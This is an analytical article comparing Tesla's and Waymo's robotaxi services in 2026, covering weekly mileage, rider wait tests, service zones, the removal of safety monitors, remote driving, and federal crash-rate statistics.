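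Waymo's national figure is also out of date, because its fleet grew from 3,500 cars in June to 4,000 in October. At the same mileage per car, Waymo would now drive about 4.5 million miles a week. Even if Tesla averaged 840,000, Waymo would drive about five times as far.

| Measure | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, miles per week | 438,000 (week ending 18 October 2026) | 406,000 (average, April to June 2026) |
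| Whole country, miles per week | 558,000 (best week reported by late October 2026) | 3.9 million (average, April to June 2026) |
| Whole country, total without a driver or monitor | 1 million (3 September 2026) | 271.3 million (end of June 2026) |
| Whole country, total that may include monitored miles | 10 million (2 December 2026) | – |

### From miles to rides

The name "rider-only" is slightly misleading because Waymo's figure includes miles with nobody in the car. A company can therefore increase its mileage without carrying more people if its cars drive farther between customers. In California, where companies must report their trips to the state, nearly half of Waymo's recent miles carried no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave about 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, its busiest month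 in the state.

Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid trips a week across 11 cities in June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), which works out at roughly eight miles driven per trip. At that rate, Waymo's 406,000 weekly miles in Austin were about 52,000 trips. Tesla's 438,000 miles would be about 56,000 trips, but fewer if its cars travel farther to reach customers or take longer routes. Tesla's 8% lead in miles is therefore too small to show that it gave more rides.

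### Journalists' ride tests

Customers notice the wait more than the mileage, and reporters measured it several times in spring 2026.

In the most systematic test, a Reuters reporter checked the wait for a Tesla robotaxi in Austin eight times a day for three weeks in April, about 168 times in all. The wait exceeded 15 minutes in about half the checks, and in more than a quarter it was at least 25 minutes, according to Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* (2026). No car was available in 27% of the checks.

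The same article describes a smaller test by the Austin American-Statesman. Its reporters ordered two Teslas, with waits of 29 and 13 minutes. The newspaper put the usual wait for a Waymo at three to six minutes, or 10 to 15 minutes at peak times.

A Bloomberg reporter took 10 Tesla rides over several weeks in May and June, Insurance Journal reported. Waits reached 30 minutes, and at times the app displayed a high-demand message and would not accept bookings. Three rides had a monitor in the front seat. One driverless car arrived but would not start, and the remote assistant told the reporter to order another, which was 13 minutes away. Cars also stopped across the street or several buildings from the right address. One dropped the reporter in an alley, where it briefly blocked a truck.

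Waymo did better in a similar test the previous summer. A Business Insider reporter took eight Waymo rides in Austin, some early in the morning and others during the 5 p.m. rush, and waited about seven minutes on average. Every pick-up and drop-off was in the right place, according to the account that Business News Orange County (2025) reposted.

Tests this small are more informative about waits than about breakdowns. Every booking yields a waiting time, so even ten give some idea of what is normal. Breakdowns are rarer, and one failed start in ten rides is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 45%. Reuters' sample is large enough to be useful. If its checks were independent, the true share of times with no car available was probably between 20% and 34%. Checks on the same day are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is somewhat greater. Obi's much larger set of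 simulated requests in the Bay Area also found that Tesla's waits were the longest, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to a few reporters' bad luck.

These tests all took place before September 2026, when Tesla began adding hundreds of cars. Waits in Austin have probably fallen since then, and repeating Reuters' checks would show by how much.

In September, a Reddit user complained that a Cybercab took 70 minutes to drive from a supermarket in north Austin to the Domain, a shopping district normally about 10 minutes away by highway. The car avoided highways and, according to other riders, level railway crossings, so it drove far south beside a commuter line until it could cross the tracks on a bridge. Adding cars to the fleet won't solve this routing problem. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, also reports that the ride cost $20 and that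 Tesla's app showed a price estimate beforehand but no journey time.

This is one person's account, and the route was probably unusually bad. But the explanation fits Musk's remark in April that the cars were nervous about railway crossings. The detour also shows another weakness of mileage as a measure, since every extra mile counted towards Tesla's total.

### Service areas and hours

Waymo opened in Austin with a 37-square-mile zone and doubled it in the summer of 2025. Tesla then had about a dozen cars in a zone less than half the size of Waymo's, according to Saleem's *Waymo Just Doubled Its Robotaxi Coverage Area In Austin*. By March 2026 Tesla's zone had grown to about 245 square miles, more than three times the size of Waymo's in mid-2025. Tesla's driverless cars at first covered only part of that area, but on 3 June the company announced that they covered all of it, Reuters reported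 in *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

Tesla enlarged its zone much faster than its fleet that winter, which helps explain the waits. When free cars are scattered at random over an area, the average straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one is:

distance in miles = 1 ÷ (2 × √(free cars per square mile))

The distance is proportional to the square root of the area per car, so making a zone four times as large doubles the distance unless the number of cars also quadruples.

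The table applies this to fleet figures from specific dates. Its estimates rest on four assumptions: a quarter of the cars are free at any moment, the route by road is 1.3 times the straight line, cars average 15 miles an hour, and Tesla's zone stayed at 245 square miles until October. There are two counts of Tesla's Austin fleet for spring 2026. City officials put it at about 50 in a presentation cited by Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026), while Electrek reported in June that volunteers had seen only 16 cars there in a week.

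| Fleet | Cars | Zone (square miles) | Cars per square mile | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, late summer 2025 | 100 | 74 | 1.35 | 4.5 minutes |
| Tesla, May 2026 (officials' count) | 50 | 245 | 0.20 | 12 minutes |
| Tesla, June 2026 (cars seen in a week) | 16 | 245 | 0.07 | 20 minutes |
| Tesla, October 2026 (Cybercabs only) | 300 | 245 | 1.22 | 5 minutes |

The estimates are crude, because real cars gather where customers are and the share that are free changes by the hour, but they are fairly close to the waits recorded in tests. About half of Reuters' waits exceeded 15 minutes, and 15 minutes is between the two estimates for that spring. The Business Insider reporter waited seven minutes for a Waymo. The last row suggests that by October Tesla had about as many cars per square mile as Waymo had a year earlier, and could have offered similar waits.

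Waits can be long even when a fleet has enough cars for its area, if all of them are busy. Tesla's opening zone in June 2025 was small enough for 10 cars to cover, and Fortune (2025) reported that a control-room screen showed only 112 rides on the first day. Customers still complained of long waits and distant pick-up points.

Tesla opened its Houston robotaxi service in April 2026 with a zone of roughly 25 square miles, where people had spotted only two of its cars, according to EVWire. A Reuters reporter got one ride there on a weeknight that spring. When she tried to book another, the app offered the same car, 13 minutes away, and then cancelled. She couldn't find another available car for the next half hour and took an Uber.

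A robotaxi service may not cover every place inside its published zone. The Star-Telegram reports that a Reuters reporter in Dallas spent nearly two hours on a five-mile trip and was dropped a 15-minute walk from his destination. The support agent told him the area was restricted, though it was inside Tesla's published zone.

Published operating hours can mislead for the same reason. If Tesla still operated 18 hours a day in Austin in April 2026, as it originally did, and Reuters' checks were typical, customers would have found no car available for the equivalent of nearly five hours a day.

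Kothari reported on 2 December that Tesla is extending its Austin zone to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. If the zone grows by a third and the fleet stays the same size, the formula implies that cars will take about 15% longer to reach customers.

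## How far Tesla has removed human supervision

Tesla appears to have run its Austin service without safety monitors since August 2026, but staff elsewhere still help the cars. They have more control than Waymo's staff because Tesla lets them drive a stuck car remotely. Neither company publishes how often its staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much either fleet depends on them.

### Removing the monitors

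In December 2025, about six months after the service opened, Tesla began letting robotaxis drive around Austin with nobody inside, according to *Tesla starts testing robotaxis in Austin with no safety driver*. Musk had promised to remove the safety monitors by the end of the year, but Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* noted that he did so only for tests and employees' rides.

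Tesla began public rides without a safety monitor on 22 January 2026. Musk announced them on X with a video from a former Tesla engineer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Elluswamy said Tesla was mixing "a few unsupervised vehicles" into a fleet that otherwise kept its monitors, and that the unsupervised share would rise. Electrek contrasted this with Musk's claim in December that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved", but called the gradual approach responsible and noted that Waymo had done the same.

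Days later Musk told investors that the amount of autonomy would increase "dramatically", essentially every month. It didn't at first, and Molla reported in *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin* that more than a month after the announcement, volunteers had identified eight driverless cars but seen only one of them in the previous week. In spring, most of Tesla's roughly 50 robotaxis still carried a monitor, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*. By late May about 30 cars in Austin were running without one, and on 3 June Tesla opened its whole Austin zone to driverless cars.

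Tesla's driverless mileage grew much faster that summer. In July the company reported 380,000 driverless miles, or about 15,000 a week since January. Six weeks later the total reached one million, as Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, so Tesla averaged about 100,000 a week over that period.

The August reports that Tesla's Austin robotaxis no longer carried monitors rest mainly on data from Robotaxi Tracker. According to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, the site's users logged 170 rides in 54 cars in Austin over two weeks, and none had a monitor. McKanna, who runs the site, had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team, which is a reason for some caution. But riders posting on Reddit and X described the same change.

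Better counting explains part of the jump. A week earlier, the site had shown only 28 active driverless Teslas in six markets, but McKanna then found that some of his data was out of date and revised the sources. The driverless fleet's apparent stall or decline earlier that summer may also have been partly a counting error.

The Cybercab is stronger evidence that Tesla has not gone back to using monitors on a large scale. It has two seats and no steering wheel, so an employee riding in one could press a stop button but could not steer, and would leave room for only one passenger. Tesla reported more than 300 Cybercabs operating in Austin in October. The company may still put employees in some of its Model Ys, for example when it tests new software.

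### How rare driverless rides were at first

One rider needed 58 trips to get a driverless Tesla. Observers estimated in January that two of about 45 cars had no monitor. If the same share of rides was driverless, about 7% of riders who kept trying would have needed 58 trips or more. The rider's experience is consistent with driverless rides being rare, but it isn't enough to estimate how rare they were, because people tend to share such stories when their luck is unusual.

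Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies produced better evidence by reporting every ride they took. Two of their 15 rides in Austin were driverless. The table compares this with later samples. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true driverless shares that would fit the result if the rides were a random sample.

| Date | Rides | Without a monitor | Plausible share of all rides | Source |
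|---|---|---|---|---|
| By early March 2026 | Jefferies analysts' rides | 2 of 15 | 2% to 40% | Molla |
| May and June 2026 | A Bloomberg reporter's rides | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | Insurance Journal |
| August 2026 | Rides logged by Robotaxi Tracker's users | 170 of 170 | 98% to 100% | The Next Web |

None of these samples was random. The August rides came mostly from users of the tracker's app, who may ride at different times and places from other customers. But the change from the first row to the last is far too large to be due to chance.

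### Chase cars

When Tesla first removed safety monitors from its public robotaxis, it sent other employees to follow them in separate cars. Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla enthusiast, posted a video of the cars following his driverless ride. In *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, Hurd (2026) concluded that the monitors were still present, but in separate vehicles. InsideEVs reported that Tesla had also used chase cars when the service opened in June 2025.

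Tesla's software drove with less human supervision after the monitors moved from the robotaxis to following cars, so Electrek understated the change when it wrote that Tesla had "just moved" them. Someone in a following car can't grab the wheel or press a button inside the robotaxi. They might be able to stop it by remote control, but Tesla has not explained what the chase crews could do. The crews could certainly reach a stranded car quickly and see mistakes that the software did not report.

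Chase cars also cost more than monitors, since each one needs a vehicle as well as an employee. Tesla could follow one or two robotaxis this way, perhaps even eight, but by autumn it would have needed hundreds of chase cars to follow every robotaxi in Austin, and people would have noticed them. Tesla probably stopped using them routinely well before then, though the date is unclear.

Hurd suggested that a software change had made Tesla more confident. Earlier versions of Full Self-Driving handed control to the driver as soon as certain errors occurred, whereas a new version kept trying to recover. A driverless car needs a similar ability because it has no driver to take over. The change also makes disengagement counts harder to compare over time, since an error that once counted as a disengagement may now go unrecorded.

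### Remote assistance and remote driving

Remote staff can help a car in two ways. With remote assistance, they give advice, and the software decides whether and how to act on it. With remote driving, a person controls the steering and speed from a desk. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, explained this distinction to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven self-driving companies about their remote staff in February 2026.

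Waymo told Markey that its agents only assist its cars, responding when a car sends a request rather than watching particular cars. An agent might confirm whether a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds, and the car can reject the suggestion. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

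Tesla lets its remote staff do more than Waymo does. In a reply to Senator Markey dated 26 March, Tesla said they can nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, reboot its systems or change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it, but they may take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less and cannot then go faster than 10 mph. Tesla said this is rare and saves waiting for someone to come and move the car.

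A speed limit makes sense because the operator sees the road with a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4.4 feet at 10 mph and nearly 18 feet at 40 mph. Tesla did not disclose its delay.

Crash reports show that Tesla has used remote driving on public roads. In Austin, a remote operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May 2026, a third operator hit a hidden tree stump in Houston at 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end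 road, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

The three cases come from a database of crashes, which leaves out every time a remote operator moved a car without hitting anything. Electrek took them as a sign of how badly remote driving goes, but three minor crashes would be alarming only if there had been few takeovers, such as ten rather than 10,000.

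In both Austin cases, the safety monitor asked for remote help. Two months after the second crash, Tesla told Markey that its staff connect to a car only when the software or a rider requests it. With no monitor aboard, the software has to detect that the car is stuck, or a passenger has to call.

### How many people are helping

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time. Its fleet had about 3,000 cars when the company wrote to Markey, or about 43 for each agent on duty. Some of those cars are always parked, so the amount of driving is a better measure. Waymo reported more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. At an average of 15 mph, each agent would have about 23 moving cars to support.

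One person can't continuously supervise 23 cars, so the figures support Waymo's claim that its agents only respond to requests. But they don't show that requests are rare. If each agent handled one a minute, the cars would average one request for every six miles driven.

About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Markey objected that the overseas agents need only a Philippine driving licence and have a slower connection, with a typical delay of 250 milliseconds compared with 150 in the United States. The delay matters less for advice than for remote driving, because the car keeps control while it waits. But bad advice can still do harm. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

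Tesla has not said how many remote operators it has, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many cars each operator supports. It has said only that the operators work in Austin and Palo Alto, and that all are Tesla employees who have held a US driving licence for at least three years.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the software often asks for confirmation when it could safely continue. That objection is fair, and Waymo could address it by publishing how often an agent's advice changed what the car did, but it treats that figure as a trade secret too.

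The lack of data makes individual mistakes hard to interpret. In August 2026 a passenger in Austin filmed a driverless Tesla hesitating and then driving through a line of plastic posts. The Next Web noted that nobody outside Tesla knows whether the software decided this alone or a remote operator approved it.

### Waymo's shutdown in San Francisco

Waymo's shutdown in San Francisco during the power cut of 20 December 2025 showed that driverless cars can need more help than a company's staff can give. Waymo had designed its cars to ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing an intersection with dark traffic lights, and that day the staff could not handle all the requests. Cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections, adding to the congestion. This account comes from Tesla's summary of Waymo's explanation, in a February 2026 filing to California's transport regulator.

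A simple example shows why this can happen suddenly. Suppose all 70 agents serve one city, each request takes 30 seconds, and each car reaches a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute. With 200 cars on the road, they keep up and each car waits only 30 seconds. With 500 cars, the average wait rises to about a minute and a half, and with 1,000 it is about five minutes.

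A flood or network failure could also affect a whole fleet at once. A company can keep extra staff for such days, or it can train its cars to proceed without human guidance.

Tesla used the blackout to promote its own approach. In a filing of 30 January 2026, it told the regulator that its Bay Area cars had completed every ride that day without interruption because its software treats dark traffic lights as four-way stops. That may be a better rule than asking for confirmation. But all of those cars had a human in the driver's seat who could take over if needed, so the rides are weak evidence of how Tesla's driverless cars in Austin would manage in a blackout.

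Tesla's robotaxis might also get stuck in large numbers. Tesla's operators could drive them away, but only one at a time, and that takes longer than answering a question from the car, as Waymo's staff do.

### Driver assistance in California, Level 4 in Texas

In November 2025, Tesla told the California regulator that its ride-hailing cars there used Level 2 driver assistance and were "wholly distinct" from autonomous vehicles because a human had to supervise them. Six months later, it certified to Texas that its robotaxis were Level 4. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) asked whether the same vehicles could have different capabilities in different places, and noted that Tesla had not explained how it reached the Level 4 classification.

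The two statements don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different services. In its February filing in California, Tesla described the Californian service as Level 2 but called the Austin one "autonomous" in a footnote. Tesla had also been reporting its Austin crashes to NHTSA under the category for automated driving systems, which covers Level 3 and above. So it was already treating Austin separately before the Texas rules took effect.

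The same model of car can also have two SAE levels, because the level depends on how a system divides the work between the car and a human, not on how well the car drives.

Tesla has not explained how or when the Austin software differed from the Californian version. In its letter to Markey, the company said it had operated a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025. But it kept a monitor on every public ride for the first seven months, so outsiders could not tell whether it had designed the software for Level 4 or was using much the same software as in California.

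Tesla also had practical reasons for each label. It lacked the permits to run an autonomous ride service in California, but it could carry passengers there with a driver using Level 2 software. Gizmodo reported that the Level 2 label also spared Tesla from giving the regulator data that Waymo must supply, such as miles driven and how often a car gets stuck for more than two minutes. Waymo had asked the regulator to extend quarterly reporting to Level 2 services. Tesla objected that this would confuse two different technologies and produce "voluminous data of little value".

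Tesla's argument is reasonable for a car with an attentive driver, who can move it as soon as it gets stuck. But the same records from Austin would have helped show when the software was ready to run without a monitor.

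## Crash records of the two services

As Martinez pointed out, each car added to a fleet raises the odds of a crash. Human drivers have about 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the Austin streets where Waymo operates, according to Waymo's published benchmark. At that rate, 30 robotaxis each driving 100 miles a day would have a serious crash about once every five years, while 1,000 would have about six a year. Texas can suspend a company's authorisation over a serious injury, and Cruise never recovered from one in California. A company whose cars are only as safe as human drivers could therefore run a small service for years without trouble but would struggle to run a large one.

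### How the crash data arise

Robotaxi companies must report a crash to NHTSA if the automated system was on at any time within 30 seconds of it, so a company can't leave out a crash because its software switched off just before the impact. NHTSA requires a report whenever a crash kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow.

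Companies must also report many minor crashes. According to an official statement on OMB.report, they must report a crash with only property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck the other vehicle or object. If a robotaxi scrapes a pole while parking, the crash therefore goes into the federal database, whereas few human drivers would report it.

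The $1,000 threshold is part of the looser reporting rules that took effect on 16 June 2025, as summarised in a Federal Register notice. Tesla opened its service six days later, so those rules cover its whole record. Many of Waymo's crashes date from before the change, when it had to report crashes with less damage.

Crash figures for human drivers usually come from police records, which miss most minor crashes. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that drivers don't report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

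### One crash per 57,000 miles

The best-known estimate of Tesla's crash rate comes from Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026), which counted 14 crashes in the federal data by mid-January 2026. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) found the same number. Over an estimated 800,000 paid miles, that is one crash per 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million.

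A count of 14 crashes is small enough for luck to matter a lot. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average over the same distance is 7.7 to 23.5 crashes, or between one per 105,000 miles and one per 34,000.

The mileage is also uncertain. Carscoops reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles through November, whereas Electrek's estimate starts from the 700,000 paid miles that Tesla had reported by then. More importantly, Electrek divided all the crashes by paid miles only, although several happened with no passenger aboard. If Tesla drove 1.71 miles for every paid mile, as Waymo did in California, its cars had covered about 1.37 million miles and crashed once every 98,000 miles.

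Tesla's crash rate seems to have fallen by about half, based on Electrek's list of 14 crashes, though Electrek itself wrote that the rate "keeps getting worse". Seven of the crashes happened by the end of September 2025, and in late October Tesla put its total mileage at 250,000. The other seven happened over roughly the next 550,000 miles. A difference that size could easily be due to chance.

### Whether that is four times the human rate

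Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as human drivers, once every 57,000 miles compared with once every 229,000. The human figure is Tesla's own estimate of how far people drive between minor collisions. Electrek says it applies to the average American driver, and *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) adds that it is for drivers of Teslas. Both articles also say the robotaxis crashed about eight times as often as humans, based on a human rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

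The multiple of eight is wrong because it compares different units. The figure of 500,000 miles is close to the national average distance per crash, while a robotaxi company's record counts each time one of its own vehicles crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo gives national totals of about 10.5 million vehicles in police-reported crashes and 3.2 trillion miles driven in 2022, or one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles.

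That figure still leaves out crashes that people don't report to the police. The last row of the table adds them, using NHTSA's estimates. The range is wide because it covers any mix of injury and property-damage crashes.

| Human baseline | Miles per crash | Tesla's rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 8.8 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 304,000 | 5.3 |
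| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4.0 |
| Vehicles in all crashes, with unreported ones estimated | 120,000 to 210,000 | 2.1 to 3.6 |

Counting Tesla's empty miles as well would lower the last multiple to between 1.2 and 2.1. Even this baseline may leave out events as minor as some of those Tesla reported, such as a tyre touching a kerb at 2 mph.

Electrek's method can be misleading, as applying it to Waymo shows. In autumn 2025 Electrek counted 1,267 Waymo crashes over 125 million miles, or one every 98,600 miles. The baseline for human drivers is one crash every 229,000 miles, so Waymo would appear to crash 2.3 times as often as they do, yet it has less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile.

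Some critics think four times is too low. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), a blog post, argues that the fair comparison is with taxi drivers. It raises the multiple to six, citing a New York study which found that taxi drivers crash a third less often than other drivers. It is reasonable to expect a taxi service to be as safe as other taxis, but Waymo says no public data exist to calculate a reliable rate for taxi drivers across its cities.

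Tesla's rate also describes the software and the monitor together, since nobody outside the company knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo in Austin avoids most of these problems, because both companies report to the same database and drive in the same city. Electrek counted 51 Waymo crashes in Austin as of February 2026. Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles there by the end of 2025, so it had about 4.8 crashes per million miles, compared with Tesla's 17.5. Tesla's rate was 3.7 times as high, or about twice as high after allowing for its empty miles. NHTSA archives reports made under the older rules separately, so Electrek may have missed some of Waymo's earlier crashes, which would narrow the gap. Tesla probably had more reportable crashes per mile than Waymo in 2025, even with its monitors.

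### The descriptions Tesla withheld

For most of the robotaxi service's first year, Tesla marked the description of every crash as confidential business information. Electrek reported that it was the only company in the database to do this systematically. Outsiders could see that a Tesla had hit a fixed object at 17 mph, for example, but not what the object was or why the car hit it.

Tesla was also late to revise the severity of one crash. In July 2025, an SUV hit a robotaxi that was turning right at 2 mph. Tesla first reported only property damage, then changed the entry five months later to a minor injury with hospitalisation.

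In May 2026 Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 crashes it had reported by then, which ran from July 2025 to March 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, each of the cars had a safety monitor aboard. The descriptions fall into four groups:

- In eight crashes, another road user hit the Tesla. In four of these, a car or truck ran into the back of it at a junction. The others involved a reversing car, a bus, a motor scooter and a pedicab.
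- In six, the Tesla hit a stationary object: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a parked tow truck and, twice, a kerb. One of the kerb strikes followed a puncture, and was the crash at 17 mph.
- In two, a remote operator drove the car into a fence or a barricade.
- In one, a dog ran into the car's path. It hit the bumper and later ran away.

Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy for months, concluded that the software was not at fault in most of the crashes. It had also argued that human crash rates include collisions in which the driver was blameless. A fair comparison would therefore leave out the eight cases where someone else hit the Tesla only if the human figure left out such cases too.

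The collisions with stationary objects are more informative about how well the software drove. They suggest it had trouble judging small clearances, particularly while reversing. These low-speed scrapes are cheap to repair, but the same weakness would be more serious if a child were behind the car. Six cases are too few to estimate how likely such a collision is.

Tesla had argued that releasing the data would cause it "financial harm" because competitors could use the data to judge its progress. Once released, the crash descriptions made Tesla's record look better than the number of crashes alone had.

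### Tesla's record without monitors

In July 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The federal data already contained crashes from May and June, so Tesla must have considered them too minor to be notable. The distance was also too short to prove much. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers in Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes over 380,000 miles and have about a 30% chance of having none.

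The fullest count since then is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. It found 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data through September 2026, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles. The total is consistent with an earlier count by Electrek (2026), which found 22 reports in July.

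The table sets these crashes beside the earlier figures. The last column gives the 95% range due to chance alone.

| Fleet and period | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 0.8 million (paid only) | 17.5 | 9.6 to 29.4 |
| Tesla without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 12 | 7.7 to 17.9 |
| Waymo in Austin, to the end of 2025 | 51 | 10.7 million | 4.8 | 3.5 to 6.3 |

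If Tesla's monitored cars drove as many empty miles as Waymo's, they had about 10 crashes per million miles, close to the driverless rate of 12. Removing the monitors doesn't seem to have made crashes much more common. By then Tesla had also updated its software and expanded to other cities, so the comparison can't show how many crashes the monitors had been preventing.

Tesla's driverless cars appear to have become safer as the fleet grew, though late reports could still add to the September crash count. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than mileage, citing an increase from three driverless crashes a month in early summer to nine in August. But the count fell to six in September, when Tesla drove about as far as it had in all the previous months combined. By Dow's account, the fleet reached a million driverless miles at the start of that month, so it had about 18 crashes in its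 first million miles and about six in its second.

Motorhead makes a stronger point about remote driving. It found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since Tesla began driverless rides. In two of the five, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the form's driver field, and only the written description showed that one was driving. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox contained no such case.

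On 22 October 2026, Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report, which it now updates weekly. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news item, gives the main results. The fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It used police data to estimate that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

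If average human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes, their chance of having none would be only about one in 8,000. But Tesla's claim of no injuries conflicts with a report it made to NHTSA. In September a driverless Model Y in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, one of whom said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that Tesla's federal filing classed this as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Tesla may have left it out because it had only the rider's word, or because it didn't consider hitting a pothole a crash. One injury instead of nine would still be a good result, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the weekly report against the federal data.

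The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened during driverless service, at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard, so they are poor evidence about the taxi service, although the danger to other people on the road was the same.

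### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes much more crash data than Tesla. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, including 21.1 million in Austin. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had 841 more injury crashes and 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death.

| Type of crash | Waymo, all cities | Human benchmark | Waymo, Austin | Human benchmark, Austin |
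|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.24 | 2.32 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

*Crashes per million miles, to June 2026.*

Waymo's method differs from Electrek's. Waymo leaves out minor scrapes and compares outcomes that both police and robotaxi companies usually record. It counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers, whoever was at fault. It calculates the human rate from police records in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report.

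That last adjustment favours Waymo, but it is too small to explain the result. Without it, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, still almost four times Waymo's rate. The comparison for serious injuries doesn't use this adjustment, and the difference there is larger.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. A 2024 paper by Scanlon and colleagues set out the human benchmarks. Kusano and colleagues used them to assess Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, and in 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and to individual crash types. Waymo has an interest in the result, and it both chose the method and did the analysis. But it publishes the identification number of each crash and the miles driven in each area, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

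Most of the improvement comes from crashes that a careful driver can avoid. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes make up about half of its injury crashes, probably because its cars can do little about an inattentive driver behind them.

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, wrote that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features, whereas a passenger who chose an Uber over a Waymo would usually get a sober driver in a fairly new car. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual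 averages.

These objections could reduce Waymo's advantage but are unlikely to remove it. If ride-hailing drivers have a third fewer injury crashes than average, as the New York study found for taxis, Waymo's rate is still 73% lower than theirs. Zipper is right that the comparison is unresolved for minor crashes, since nobody has a good count of how many human drivers have. The comparison is also uncertain for deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three at the national rate over the distance Waymo has driven.

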